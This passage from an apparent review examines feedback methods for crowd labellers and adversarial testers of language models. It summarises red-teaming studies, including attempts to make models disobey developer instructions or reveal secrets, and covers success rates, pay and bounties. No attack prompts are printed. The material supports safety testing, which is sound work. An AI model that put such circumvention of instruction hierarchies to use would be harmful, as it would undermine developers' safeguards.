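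That gain is also less certain than it appears from the researchers' statistical test. They treated every submitted image as a separate observation, although just 24 workers produced all the images in the group without feedback. If a few of those workers happened to be careless, the result of the comparison would change.

The timing result may matter more to a manager than the averages. Quality declined as workers did more tasks if they got no feedback or got it only at the start, but it held steady if they got feedback regularly. People may forget what they learned, or they may work more carefully while they expect another check. Either explanation is a reason to spread feedback over a project instead of giving it all in the training round.

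### Which effects carried over to new items

*Working in Pairs* (Ho and Yin, 2018) tested whether workers who discuss an item do better on the next one. The first experiment used three tasks: telling huskies from malamutes, reading number plates and transcribing short audio clips. On discussion items, workers answered alone, then spent two minutes in a chat room with someone who had the same item, after which they could change their answer. One group did two discussion items followed by four items alone, while the other did the four solo items first.

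Discussion improved workers' answers to the items they discussed. When Ho and Yin pooled many workers' answers about the dogs by majority vote, the error rate was about 20% without discussion and about 10% with it. But workers who had just had two discussions did no better than the others on the next two items, which everyone answered alone.

A second set of experiments used a task much more like preference labelling. Workers saw two meals and chose the one with more of a certain nutrient, such as protein. In some versions, they learned after the discussion whether they were right and read an expert's explanation for at least 15 seconds. Ho and Yin also varied whether the next two items involved the same nutritional point. They compared workers' solo answers on those items with those of people who had neither a discussion nor an explanation.

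| Before the solo items | Topic of the solo items | Workers | Fewer errors on the solo items? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discussion | Same | 386 | No (p = 0.84) |
| Discussion and expert explanation | Random | 432 | No (p = 0.38) |
| Discussion and expert explanation | Same | 334 | Yes (p = 0.019) |

The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the treatment had no effect. A follow-up gave all 494 workers the expert explanations but let only half of the workers discuss the items. Error rates on the later items were 22.7% without discussion and 27.3% with it, a difference that could be due to chance. The explanations therefore probably caused the improvement, but because every worker received them, the follow-up can't show how much they helped.

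Judging by the chat logs, discussion alone probably taught so little because workers reached conclusions that were too specific to help with later questions. For example, a pair might agree that a meal with peanut butter has more protein than one with banana, but this was not much use when one of them later had to compare peanut butter with cream cheese. The expert explanation, by contrast, included the general point that nuts and nut products are good sources of protein.

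This is the best available evidence on what to put in a correction to a preference labeller. "Only A starts each sentence with g" settles one comparison of goldfish poems, whereas "Check every instruction in the request before you compare style" also applies to the next request, even if it is for a recipe. It also makes sense to group practice pairs by rule, so that labellers can apply an explanation to a new case soon after reading it.

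The evidence is still thin. Only one of the three tests gave a positive result. Running three tests makes a chance positive more likely, and a standard correction would raise the p-value from 0.019 to about 0.057. Ho and Yin also measured the benefit on only two items, minutes after the explanations. They acknowledge that six short tasks may be too few for people to learn much, and nobody checked whether any learning lasted until the following week.

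### How training examples can bias later labels

People learn things from examples that the author didn't intend to teach, such as how often each answer is correct. Hettiachchi and colleagues warn that the choice of training examples can bias results. They cite a study by Le and colleagues in which workers sorted items by relevance. According to the summary in *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help*, the work was most accurate when the training items were spread evenly across the possible labels.

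Unrepresentative practice pairs can mislead a preference labeller even when every correction in the training round is right. Suppose the longer answer is better in half of a project's pairs but in 80% of its practice pairs. A labeller who takes the practice pairs as typical starts each new pair with odds of 4 to 1 in favour of the longer answer. If the content of a new pair favours the shorter answer by 3 to 1, the labeller should choose the shorter one with 75% confidence. But combining that evidence with the skewed starting odds gives 4 to 3 for the longer answer, so the labeller picks the wrong one.

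If a manager teaches labellers with the gold items meant to catch those who always pick the longer answer, labellers may conclude that the shorter answer is usually better. Managers should therefore keep teaching pairs separate from checking pairs, and balance the teaching set on length, position, formatting and anything else that labellers might use as a shortcut.

Balanced practice examples can lead labellers to overuse a rare label. If half the practice answers are harmful but only 5% of the real ones are, labellers may start flagging harmless answers. Telling them that the practice mix is artificial should help, but comparing how often they flag harm, or choose the longer answer, on similar ordinary items before and after training is more reliable. A large shift on items the training didn't cover suggests that labellers learned something from the examples besides the intended rule.

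### Pointing a labeller towards an expert's criteria

Explained corrections require someone to find the labels worth correcting. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, propose to find them through the reward model. An expert labels a small set of pairs, and a labeller labels a much larger set, on which the researchers train a reward model. They then estimate, for each of the labeller's choices, whether giving it slightly more weight in training would make the model fit the expert's choices better or worse:

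influence of a label = −(gradient of the loss on the expert's pairs)ᵀ × H⁻¹ × (gradient of the loss on that label)

The loss measures how badly the model predicts the choices. A gradient describes how fast, and in which direction, the loss changes as the model's parameters change. H describes how sharply the training loss curves. A positive influence means that training on the label makes the model agree less with the expert.

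For example, suppose a model has a single parameter, which sets how much it rewards length and is now 1, and one answer in every pair is one unit longer than the other. The expert prefers the shorter answer, which gives a gradient of 0.73. If the labeller prefers the longer answer, the gradient for that label is −0.27 and its influence is 0.20 divided by H, a positive number, so the label moves the model away from the expert's view of length. If the labeller prefers the shorter answer, the influence is −0.53 divided by H, and the label moves the model closer to the expert's view.

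Min and colleagues used this to adjust the criteria of a simulated labeller, Bob, to match those of a simulated expert, Alice. Each was a formula that took a weighted sum of the scores real people had given an answer for correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity in an NVIDIA dataset. Alice's formula gave correctness a weight of 1.04 and verbosity −0.33. If one answer scores a point higher on correctness, two points lower on verbosity and the same on the rest, Alice prefers it by 1.70. If Bob's weights for correctness and verbosity were both 0.5, he would prefer the other answer by 0.5.

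Alice labelled 432 pairs and Bob labelled 8,218. The researchers sorted Bob's labels into helpful and harmful ones by their influence, and an algorithm used the difference between the two groups to calculate new weights for him. Bob's agreement with Alice rose by 15.8%, but the accuracy of the reward model trained on his labels rose by only 2.2%. The method also worked with as few as 50 of Alice's labels.

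The simulation leaves out most of what makes feedback hard. Bob never misreads an answer, because he and Alice work from identical scores. He also adopts his new weights exactly, whereas a person would have to look at examples, guess what they have in common and remember it. Min and colleagues acknowledge both points and call for experiments with real labellers.

Their other experiments are more informative about actual labels. Using an expert set of short, helpful answers, they picked out the 100 labels in Anthropic's preference data that most harmed the model's fit. People who reviewed these judged 47 to be mislabelled, 38 correct and 15 ties. In a random sample of 100, they judged 13 to be mislabelled. A reviewer who starts with the flagged labels would therefore find errors more than three times as fast as one who checks labels at random. But 53 of the 100 flagged labels were not judged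 to be mislabelled, so someone still has to read each one before a manager sends it out as a correction.

The expert's pairs also have to resemble the labeller's. When the researchers flipped some labels to favour longer answers, a flipped label had a higher influence than an unflipped one about 80% of the time. With expert pairs from a different dataset, this fell to 62%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

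### How far this evidence applies to preference pairs

The tasks in the experiments with meals and faces had right answers, and the experts knew them. Preference pairs are similar only when the choice depends on a fact or an explicit rule, such as whether a summary invents a detail or an answer ignores an instruction. For those pairs, we can reasonably expect explained corrections to help, at least on later items that involve the same rule. The experiments give no evidence that corrections help with choices between a warm answer and a brisk one. A labeller can learn to predict the expert's taste, and agreement will rise, but a developer who wanted to know what people prefer will be measuring the expert's preferences instead.

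The likely gains from feedback also look modest compared with those from buying more labels. Feedback without bonuses or blocking was associated with an improvement of about two points in the face experiment, while using three labels per pair instead of one raised agreement between OpenAI's labellers and its researchers by five points. The two scales differ, so this comparison is only a rough guide to spending.

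Extra labels can't correct a mistake that most labellers share, such as thinking that "helpful" means "detailed". Explaining the mistake once to the whole team might correct it. Reviewers can therefore probably help most by looking for mistakes that many labellers share and letting the majority vote correct the scattered ones.

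## Giving feedback to adversarial testers

Adversarial testing has no reference answers, so managers have to decide what makes a prompt good before they can give testers feedback, and the possible standards often conflict.

The most useful experiments studied similar tasks. In two, people wrote questions or statements meant to be hard for language models, and in a third, people tested apps for faults. People in all three looked for what a system gets wrong, but none were trying to make a chatbot produce something harmful.

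### Five measures of a good prompt

The obvious measure is success, meaning that the model did something it shouldn't. Even this takes care, because a model can reply differently to the same prompt. If a prompt works one time in ten, a tester who sends it 30 times has a 96% chance of at least one success. A fairer measure is the share of successes in a fixed number of new runs of the prompt.

People also disagree about what counts as a success. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), 324 American crowd workers made nearly 39,000 attempts to get harmful replies from Anthropic's models. Testers rated their own success from 0 to 4, and three reviewers rated a sample of 1,000 conversations on the same scale. Agreement among the four raters (Fleiss's κ) was only 0.32. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the scale to success or failure,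 and to 0.55 when they also left out the tester's own rating.

Severity is how much harm the reply could do. A mild insult and dangerous medical advice may both count as successes, but a developer will want to fix the advice first. Testers may be poor judges of severity. Ganguli and colleagues asked their testers how harmful the replies were and got no clear signal. They also doubted that some testers knew enough about technical subjects to judge the answers they got.

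Realism is how likely an ordinary user, or a real abuser, would be to write something similar. Novelty is how few other testers have found the same weakness. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *More than a Judge*, a study of people who test software for pay, give a simple formula for it:

novelty score = maximum score / number of reports of the same fault

If the maximum score is 10, a fault that appears in only one report scores 10, and one that appears in 40 reports scores 0.25. Testers get the score for each fault only once, however often they report it.

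Coverage describes a whole collection of prompts. If a developer lists 35 areas to test and the prompts test 28 of them, coverage is 80%. Another prompt raises coverage only if it tests an area that nobody has tried.

| Measure | What the manager wants to know | How to calculate it |
|---|---|---|
| Success | Does the model break the rule? | Share of fresh runs in which judges say it did |
| Severity | How much harm could the reply do? | Ratings from people who know the subject |
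| Realism | Would a real user write this? | Judges' ratings, or comparison with conversations that users reported |
| Novelty | Do we already know about this weakness? | Maximum score divided by the number of reports |
| Coverage | How much of the plan have testers tried? | Areas tried divided by areas planned |

### How rewarding one measure can lower another

Suppose two testers, Dina and Emil, make 20 attempts each. Dina succeeds 12 times, always through the same weakness, which other testers have already reported 28 times. Emil succeeds only 4 times, but through 4 different weaknesses, each reported by one other tester. Their success rates are 60% and 20%. On the novelty formula, Dina scores 10/40, or 0.25, and Emil scores 4 × 10/2, or 20. If a manager sends them only their success rates, Emil will conclude that he should work more like Dina.

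Rewarding novelty alone would cause other problems. A tester earns the full 10 points for a trivial fault that nobody else bothered to report, while ten testers who independently find a serious weakness earn 1 point each. Those ten reports are good evidence that real users will run into the weakness too, so the formula gives the lowest scores to some of the findings most likely to come up in real use.

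Broader coverage can also lower a tester's success rate. Suppose Dina succeeds 60% of the time in her usual area and would succeed 10% of the time in a new one. If she spends half of her 20 attempts in the new area, she can expect 7 successes instead of 12. The project gains more information, but her score falls by 42%. She would be sensible to ignore advice to explore if her pay or future work depends on that score.

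Pay can have this effect even when it doesn't depend on success. Ganguli and colleagues paid MTurk workers $7.50 to $9.50 for each set of five conversations. Some workers reused one request with small changes, which let them finish more sets per hour. The researchers attributed this reuse to the pay. About 80% of all attempts came from roughly 50 workers, so a few people's habits could shape much of the dataset.

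### A randomised trial with question writers

*What Ingredients Make for an Effective Crowdsourcing Protocol for Difficult NLU Data* (Nangia, Sugawara and colleagues, 2021) reports the randomised trial closest to a test of feedback for adversarial testers. MTurk workers read a passage and wrote two multiple-choice questions about it, each with four possible answers. The questions had to have one clear answer but be hard for anyone who hadn't read the passage carefully. The researchers randomly assigned each worker to one of four groups and collected about 1,500 questions per group.

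The baseline group only wrote questions. A second group also justified each question in one to three sentences, explaining how to reach the answer and what made the question hard. The other two groups first took a tutorial in which they compared pairs of questions for ambiguity, difficulty, creativity and the quality of the wrong answers. They then wrote questions in three small practice rounds, each followed by an assessment, before writing the questions that went into the dataset.

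In the expert group, three researchers assessed at least four questions per worker in each practice round. Workers who passed got a message comparing their difficulty and creativity scores with the average. The message also listed the share of their questions that were ambiguous (with examples), the share that had convincing wrong answers, and their best and worst questions. In the crowd group, experts assessed the first practice round, and the best 20% of workers assessed the other two.

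To measure the result, the researchers compared how often people and language models answered the questions correctly. A question may be hard for a model only because it is ambiguous, so they focused mainly on questions where everyone who checked the answers agreed. The gap in the table is people's accuracy minus the model's on those questions, in percentage points. The two models, RoBERTa and UnifiedQA, are much weaker than current chatbots.

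| Group | Gap, RoBERTa | Gap, UnifiedQA | RoBERTa's accuracy on all questions | Agreement on the answers (α) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 7.0 | 2.9 | 88.8% | 0.81 |
| Written justifications | 5.5 | 2.9 | 86.5% | 0.77 |
| Crowd feedback | 9.7 | 1.4 | 81.8% | 0.71 |
| Expert feedback | 13.9 | 6.7 | 81.3% | 0.67 |

With expert feedback, the gap was about twice as large as at baseline for both models, but the questions were also less clear. Among the questions checked most thoroughly, people were unanimous on 58% of those from the expert group, compared with 71% at baseline. Combining these shares with RoBERTa's accuracy gives about 8.5 questions per 100 in the expert group that were both unanimous and too hard for the model, compared with 5.6 at baseline, so the yield rose by only about half.

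The expert group also wrote more generic questions, such as asking for the main point of the passage. These made up 15% of a sample from that group, compared with 3% at baseline. Nangia and colleagues suggest that the difficulty came mostly from subtle answer options rather than original questions. A manager should look for a similar side effect among adversarial testers, who may also find a way to improve their score that adds little variety.

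The difference between expert and crowd feedback is less certain. On the full datasets, RoBERTa did almost equally well on both groups' questions (81.3% and 81.8%). On the unanimous questions, its accuracy differed by 3.5 points, but the margin of error is about 5.6 points because each group had fewer than 300 questions. The evidence from UnifiedQA is stronger, with a difference of 4.6 points and a margin of about 3.7. Both margins are underestimates, because many of the questions came from the same writers.

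There are still good reasons to prefer the experts. They agreed with each other much more when assessing questions (α was 0.65, against 0.33 for the crowd assessors). The crowd group's questions also became harder mainly between the first and second practice rounds, after the only assessment by experts. Before having experienced testers review newcomers, a manager should check that the reviewers agree on what makes a good prompt.

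The trial can't show that the feedback itself caused the improvement, because the expert group also had a tutorial, practice, bonuses for passing and repeated selection, and no group went through the same selection without feedback. Only the top 60% continued after the tutorial, and the top 80% after each practice round. Those cut-offs alone would leave 31% of the people who finished the tutorial, but only 20% reached the final round, so the rest presumably dropped out. The final questions may be harder mostly because the best and most persistent writers wrote them.

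Written justifications clearly failed. Of the 100 that the researchers read, 48 were copies or near-copies of others, and nearly all of those were trivial. Self-assessment did help the product reviewers studied by Dow and colleagues, but those reviewers could revise their work afterwards. This trial gave writers no reason to take their explanations seriously. A box labelled "Why is this a good prompt?" will probably have little effect if nobody reads the answers.

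### Feedback to a whole team

Assessing each writer took the experts about 30 minutes per round. A quicker approach is to study everyone's work together and give the whole team the same advice. *Does Putting a Linguist in the Loop Improve NLU Data Collection?* (Parrish, Huang and colleagues, 2021) tested this with 99 MTurk workers over five weekly rounds. The workers read a text and wrote one statement that was definitely correct, one that might be correct and one that was definitely incorrect. Models then had to classify each statement as one of these three types.

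In earlier datasets of this kind, writers had habits that gave the answer away, such as using certain words mainly in incorrect statements. Each week, five linguists looked for such habits. One group of workers then got a list of banned words and an optional challenge, such as using knowledge that wasn't in the text, with a bonus of 5 to 10 cents for taking it up. Another group got the same advice and could also talk to the linguists on Slack. A baseline group got neither the advice nor the Slack access.

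At the end, a model trained on older data of the same kind was right on 87% of the baseline group's statements, 82% of those from the group with the linguists' constraints and 84% of those from the group that could also chat. The constraints seemed to make the data harder, but the size of the effect is unclear because the groups already differed in the first round, before any advice, when the figures were 84%, 82% and 86%. The group with constraints but no chat may have written slightly harder statements from the start, although with 500 statements per group, chance could also explain differences of that size.

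There is better evidence that the advice fixed the problems it targeted. The researchers trained models to guess the right label from the workers' statements alone, without the texts. The models' accuracy rose over the five rounds in all three groups because they had more data to learn from, but it rose less where the linguists had intervened (p = 0.049). The advice had no other detectable benefit, and models trained on the new data did no better on two datasets from elsewhere.

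Chat with the linguists had no measurable effect on the data, though it nearly doubled the time they spent on the project. With their time valued at $40 an hour, each example cost 31% more than at baseline with constraints alone, and 58.5% more with both constraints and chat. The number of workers active in the chat fell from 23 in the first round to 16 in the fourth. Among workers given constraints, those with and without chat were about equally likely to say they enjoyed the task more than usual, so the chat doesn't seem to have improved morale either.

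Workers attempted the optional challenges on only 21% to 29% of examples, and more than half said they would have done more for better pay. They also took up abstract challenges less often than concrete ones. Telling an adversarial tester to "try something more original" has the same two problems, because the advice is vague and following it takes unpaid time. The tester is more likely to change what they do if they are asked to "test whether the model gives different advice to older users" and are paid for the time it takes.

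Parrish and colleagues matched the groups on a writing test and kept three people who had declined to use a chat forum out of the chat group, so workers weren't assigned entirely at random. This probably had little effect, but it is a reason not to read much into small differences between groups.

### Feedback from software to app testers

Wang and colleagues tested automated feedback, which took no expert time per report. They recruited 20 testers from MoocTest, a Chinese platform, and divided them into two groups of ten with similar past performance. Testers planned checks of an app, carried them out and reported any faults. A system built from several language models then scored each report on its writing and its coverage of the app's listed functions.

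Both groups tested the same management app and then the same shopping app. Between the two tests, one group got feedback on its reports and revised them, while the other got no feedback. The feedback named specific faults in the writing, such as missing steps or unclear expected results, and listed the functions the tester had missed.

Revision raised the first group's average writing score from 82.8 to 91.5 out of 100 and its coverage from 75% to 96%. The gain in coverage isn't surprising, since testers had a list of what they had left out.

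The shopping app was a better test because nobody had received feedback on it yet. The group with earlier feedback scored 87.5 for writing, 8.5 points more than the other group, but its coverage was lower, at 90.0% against 93.4%. One plausible explanation is that advice to describe every step applies to any app, whereas a list of functions missed in a management app doesn't help with a shopping app. This fits Ho and Yin's result that only explanations with a general rule seemed to help on new items.

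Even the gain in writing depends heavily on a few people. Tester 18, in the group that had no feedback before the shopping app, scored 41.1 on that app and had also been the group's weakest tester on the first app. Without Tester 18, the gap between the groups falls from 8.5 points to about 4.3. With only ten testers in each group, the standard 95% confidence interval for the 8.5-point gap runs from about −3 to 20.

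When Wang and colleagues left out tester 10, who had feedback but covered little of either app, the feedback group moved ahead on coverage by 0.7 points. They didn't make the same adjustment for tester 18. Leaving both testers out of both comparisons gives a writing gap of 5.2 points and identical coverage of 94.1%.

Judging by the individual scores, most testers also seem to have gained little. Six of the ten who received feedback wrote slightly worse first reports on the shopping app than on the management app. About two-thirds of the group's net gain came from one tester, whose score rose from 60 to 91. The shopping app may have been harder to write about, since seven of the ten testers without feedback also did worse on it. If so, feedback may have prevented a decline for some people, and it may help weak writers most.

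Three features of the study make the cause of the gap uncertain. The system that gave the feedback also scored the reports, so testers may have learned what scores well, such as numbered steps, without making their reports more useful to a developer. In earlier work, the system's scores matched experts' average ratings fairly well, but that was before testers had a chance to learn its criteria. The feedback group also had more practice, because it had revised a whole set of reports before starting on the shopping app. And 16 of the 17 testers who answered a questionnaire used other AI tools during the study.

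Wang and colleagues didn't analyse the novelty of the faults that testers found, although their system can score it once all the reports are in. Novelty is the most important thing to measure for adversarial testing. If everyone gets advice based on the same list of functions, each tester's reports may improve while the team finds fewer different faults.

### The model's reply as instant feedback

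In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) had 127 remote workers in the United States test OpenAI models and improve their prompts after each failed attempt. The testers tried to make a model disobey a higher-ranking instruction, such as a developer's order to keep a number secret. They averaged 33 to 52 attempts per task, far more than a human reviewer could comment on.

When success is rare, though, a tester learns very little from most replies. Suppose half of a tester's ideas work one time in ten and the other half work one time in a hundred. If an idea fails on the first try, the chance that it is one of the better ones falls only from 50% to 48%. If it works, the chance rises to 91%. A tester who drops every idea after one refusal will therefore drop the better ideas almost as often as the worse ones.

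The systems that Guo and colleagues tested were in this range or below it. The success rate per attempt was 1.5% against the original model, GPT-5-Mini, and 0.4% after the model had extra training. It fell to 0.2% when a second check could block the trained model's replies. A refusal can be more informative than in the example, because its wording may contain a clue about what to change. But the results don't show whether testers learned from the replies, because the researchers report averages for each system, not whether later attempts worked better than earlier ones.

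Replies also depend as much on the model as on the tester. Testers succeeded on 36.2% of tasks against the original model, 11.7% against the trained model and 7.1% with the extra check. A tester who moved from the original model to the trained one would see their success rate fall by about two-thirds even if their skill hadn't changed. Managers should compare a tester's success only with that of people who had the same task and the same system. After a model update, they should also tell testers to expect more failures, or good testers may conclude that they have got worse.

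The model's reply contains no information about novelty or coverage. Dina sees 12 successes but can't tell that the project already has 28 reports of the same weakness. This information is the most useful thing for a manager to add, because only someone who can see everyone's work has it.

### How three projects instructed, scored and paid testers

Developers can also influence these measures before the work starts, through instructions and pay. *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024) describes Google DeepMind's method, which relies mainly on instructions. A program generates an assignment for each conversation that specifies the rule the tester should try to make the model break, how hard to push, and a type of use, such as entertainment or a search for information. Assignments on hate speech and stereotypes also specify a demographic group. The tester chooses the topic.

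| | Ganguli and colleagues | Weidinger and colleagues | Guo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Free choice, with one topic per conversation and a short plan in advance | A generated assignment for each conversation | Ten assignments per tester, each a different type of task |
| Scoring | Tester's own rating, a model's score and reviewers' ratings of a sample | Two raters who give reasons, and a third if they differ widely | Success or failure on rules that a program can check |
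| Pay | By the set of five conversations on MTurk, by the hour on Upwork | By time, at or above a local living wage | Base pay and a share of a bounty |

Ganguli and colleagues kept their instructions open to encourage creativity. They later found that none of the attempts involved writing computer code, although the models could write it. In their own informal tests, they also found weaknesses that the crowd had missed. Workers can't be blamed for leaving out code if nobody told them it was part of the job, so gaps in coverage may call for better assignments rather than individual feedback.

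Weidinger and colleagues show that assignments can direct testers to particular subjects. They sorted samples of conversations from several projects into 20 subject clusters, and those from their own project, STAR, fell mainly into the areas it had assigned. They describe STAR's coverage as comparably broad, but its conversations appear to have been just as concentrated as those from Anthropic's earlier project, only in different subjects. The three largest clusters contained 56% of STAR's conversations and 52% of Anthropic's.

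The same counts show that testers can cover a plan without their tests being realistic. Among conversations that real users had flagged as undesirable, 30% were about advice and recommendations and 13% were about images or software. In STAR, the shares were about 1% and zero. The testers followed their assignments, so this isn't a failure on their part. A developer who wants realistic tests should base the assignments partly on users' complaints.

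STAR also tries to make the tests and judgements more realistic by matching testers and raters to the demographic group being targeted. Half of the attempts aimed at a group came from its members, who may know better which stereotypes real abusers use. Raters from the targeted group said the model had broken the rules in 45% of these conversations, against 30% for other raters. Whether a tester is told that a prompt worked can therefore depend on who rates it. The raters' written reasons would be useful feedback, because a tester can learn more from why raters disagreed than from an average score.

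The bounty that Guo and colleagues used is a more direct incentive. For each combination of system and task, they put $30 per assigned tester into a pool and split it among the testers who succeeded. Most combinations had 17 testers, which made the bounty $510. At the average success rates, about six testers would split it for the original model, receiving about $83 each, and two would split it for the trained model, receiving about $256 each. The pay for success therefore rises with difficulty, and nobody has to judge in advance how hard each task is.

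Testers also got base pay, unlike the Outlier worker who earned nothing for two hours' work if the model never failed. Base pay is fairer and also encourages honest reporting, because a tester paid only for successes has a reason to exaggerate borderline ones. Guo and colleagues largely avoided that problem by using rules that a program can check. A project on subtler harms would need human judges, and a bounty could lead to many disputes if those judges agreed as poorly as the reviewers at Anthropic did.

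However, the bounty gives testers no reason to look for new weaknesses, since two testers who succeed in the same way earn as much as two who succeed in different ways. The bounty also discourages testers from sharing what they have learned, because each extra success reduces everyone's share. The researchers wanted this, because shared work would have made individual testers look more skilled than they were. But it rules out peer feedback, and a manager who showed one tester's successful prompt to the others would cut that tester's pay.

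None of these three projects was an experiment on feedback, so the best way to advise testers is still partly guesswork. If testers are paid for their time, they can follow a manager's advice on novelty and coverage without losing money. A message to Dina might then read: "You succeeded on 12 of 20 attempts, and others with the same model and task averaged 9. All 12 used a weakness that we had already recorded 28 times, so we don't need more examples of it. Nobody has tested how the model advises people about debt. Please spend your next two hours on that. We will pay you for the time whether or not the model fails."

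## Using professional feedback methods with short-term paid workers

Advice like the message to Dina helps only if she is still on the project and has paid time to follow it. Most feedback methods come from professions where managers can assume both.

### What feedback achieves in the professions

Kluger and DeNisi's 1996 meta-analysis, *The effects of feedback interventions on performance*, pooled 607 results from many kinds of task. On average, feedback improved performance by 0.41 standard deviations. If performance follows a bell curve, the average person with feedback did better than about 66% of people without it.

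But feedback made performance worse in more than a third of cases. Kluger and DeNisi noted in a later summary that this contradicts the common belief about feedback. Chance can't explain most of these failures. The 607 results came from 23,663 observations, an average of about 39 each. If the true effect were always 0.41, samples of that size would give a negative result only about 10% of the time. Whether the feedback was positive or negative didn't explain the failures either. Kluger and DeNisi proposed that feedback helps less when it draws people's attention away from the task and towards themselves. If so, "check every instruction first" is a safer message to a labeller than "you are in the bottom fifth of the team".

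Health care has the largest body of trials on feedback at work. In "audit and feedback", someone measures how often a doctor or nurse follows recommended practice and reports the result to them, much as a manager might report a labeller's score on gold items. Cochrane's *Audit and feedback* reviews 292 randomised trials, 81% of them with doctors. In trials that compared feedback with no feedback, the median gain was 2.7 percentage points, and at least a quarter of the 558 outcomes showed no gain or a decline. The weighted average was higher, at 6.2 points (95% confidence interval 4.1 to 8.2), probably because some trials reported large improvements. Many trials combined feedback with teaching or reminders, so feedback may not have caused all of the improvement.

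Gains were larger when professionals had more room to improve, and when the feedback covered an individual instead of a team, came from a respected colleague the recipient knew, or included a plan for what to do next. Comparing people with top performers or a benchmark seemed to help, but comparing them with their peers' average had no clear effect. Nangia and colleagues compared their question writers with the average, so a manager who copies their messages might use a benchmark instead.

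Most of these patterns come from comparing different trials, so the evidence for them is weaker than the evidence for the overall gain. Contrary to the reviewers' expectations, repeated feedback was associated with smaller effects. That doesn't fit the experiment with boxes around faces, in which quality held steady only if workers kept getting feedback. Nobody knows which result would apply to preference labels.

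Frame-of-reference training is the professional method closest to a labeller's training round. Organisations use it to teach managers and assessors a shared standard for scoring people's work. Experts first agree on scores for a set of examples. Trainees learn what each point on the scale means, score the examples on their own, and then see the experts' scores and the reasons for them.

The practice comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues gave OpenAI's labellers worked in much the same way, as did the two quizzes in the tutorial by Nangia and colleagues. Workers saw the right answers immediately in the first quiz but not in the second, which was a test. Software can run both quizzes at almost no cost per worker. But this kind of training can only pass on a standard that the experts already share. The three psychiatrists who scored mental-health answers still disagreed about disclaimers after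 practising with a scoring guide for 90 minutes.

### What short-term raters often lack

All these methods assume that people have paid time to read their feedback and will do similar work again. They also assume that people trust the source, gain something by improving and can object if they think the feedback is wrong. Most of these assumptions usually hold for a hospital doctor, but possibly none hold for a rater on a six-week contract.

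Paid time is the easiest condition to check. Most respondents to the survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity earned nothing while they waited for tasks, so a message sent between tasks will reach many raters during unpaid time. The problem is worse for people paid by the task. Chiang, Kasunic and Savage (2018) report in *Crowd Coach* that writing and reading advice added 25% to the time some workers spent in earlier peer-review schemes. If those workers finish the same number of tasks, their hourly pay falls by 20%, for example from $15 to $12.

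Whether workers can apply advice depends on what they do next as well as on how long they stay. Most of the Cochrane trials dealt with prescribing or ordering tests, which doctors do every week. The GlobalLogic worker who gets different tasks every day may stay for years and never see the same guideline twice. In Ho and Yin's experiments, explanations seemed to help only when the next items raised the same point, so a manager should send a correction just before the worker does more items of that kind. If no more are coming, it's better to spend the time on the guideline for the next project.

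Workers also need a reason to improve. Doctors who improve gain reputation and help their patients, but a labeller who becomes more accurate often earns the same rate until the project ends. Chiang and colleagues argue that most crowd workers care more about increasing their earnings than about producing better work. A manager can reward improvement with better-paid tasks or a longer contract, though this mixes feedback with incentives.

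Workers' freedom to dispute feedback matters most when the reference answers are unreliable. OpenAI's researchers may have been wrong in more than half of their disagreements with labellers about summaries, and labellers who can object will expose some such mistakes. But a worker who fears being suspended without explanation, as one MTurk worker described, has good reason to accept a wrong correction and follow it in later work. To get honest objections, a manager can pay for the time spent writing them, have a second reviewer read them, and leave the worker's score unchanged until that reviewer decides.

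### How gig tutors received a platform's professional standards

In *Supporting Tutors in the Gig Economy with Automated Feedback*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied the remaining condition, trust, on Ringle, a platform for one-to-one online English lessons. They took the standards that Ringle's staff used to judge applicants' mock lessons and built an AI system to apply them to real lessons. It scored transcripts and tutors' notes from 1 to 5 in nine categories, such as lesson structure and engagement. The researchers adjusted the system until its scores agreed well enough with senior evaluators' scores. New tutors got reports after their first, fifth and tenth lessons, as well as any ratings and comments their learners left.

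Afterwards, 36 tutors answered the same questions about both sources on a seven-point scale. They rated the automated scores significantly lower than learner feedback on six of seven dimensions:

- how well they understood the feedback
- its accuracy
- its fairness
- how favourable it was
- how qualified the evaluator was
- its impact

There was no significant difference on the seventh measure, whether they took up the feedback. The automated scores still averaged above the midpoint on everything except the evaluator's qualifications.

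Some tutors said the scores helped them understand what the platform expected, and a few used them to track their progress. Others objected that the system did not account for a learner's requests or a shortage of time. They also wanted reasons for the scores, since the reports contained only numbers. Learners and the software both used a five-point scale, so a tutor with top marks from learners could get a middling score from the software and not know why. Most learner ratings were very positive, and many lessons had none. A labeller with a 99% approval rate from past clients and a 78% match with the reference answers could be just as confused, and a manager should explain that the two figures measure different things.

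The similar uptake is encouraging but weak evidence. A comparison of 36 people will often miss a difference smaller than about half a standard deviation. Park and colleagues also excluded tutors who hadn't read all the feedback, and those tutors were probably the least likely to use it. Above all, the tutors reported their own uptake, so the study measured what they thought of the feedback and not whether their lessons improved.

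### Ratings and advice from other workers

Managers with few experts may want experienced workers to review newcomers. Newcomers may also find these reviewers easier to trust. *Crowd Guilds* tested this in a two-week experiment with 300 MTurk workers. In one group, a random sample of each worker's tasks went to a reviewer one level higher, and neither knew who the other was. The reviewer gave a rating from 1 to 4 and a written comment, and good ratings moved the worker up a level. Workers in the control group also reviewed each other's tasks, but nobody received the reviews and there were no levels.

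Reviewers were stricter when their ratings had consequences, giving an average of 2.5 instead of 3.0. In the guild group, workers' average ratings had a correlation of 0.36 with their accuracy on items with known answers. In the control group, the correlation was 0.18 and could have been due to chance. The researchers concluded that guilds produce more accurate ratings. They may be right, but with around 100 workers in each group, a gap this large would arise by chance nearly 20% of the time. A correlation of 0.36 also explains only about 13% of the variation in accuracy, which is too little to decide whom to dismiss.

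The evidence that guilds improve the work is even weaker. In a regression that adjusted for peer ratings, guild membership was associated with about three more points of accuracy (p = 0.07). Peer ratings were half a point lower in the guild, and each rating point was associated with about 4.1 points of accuracy, so without that adjustment the guild's advantage would be only about one point. Workers who found the feedback more useful weren't more accurate.

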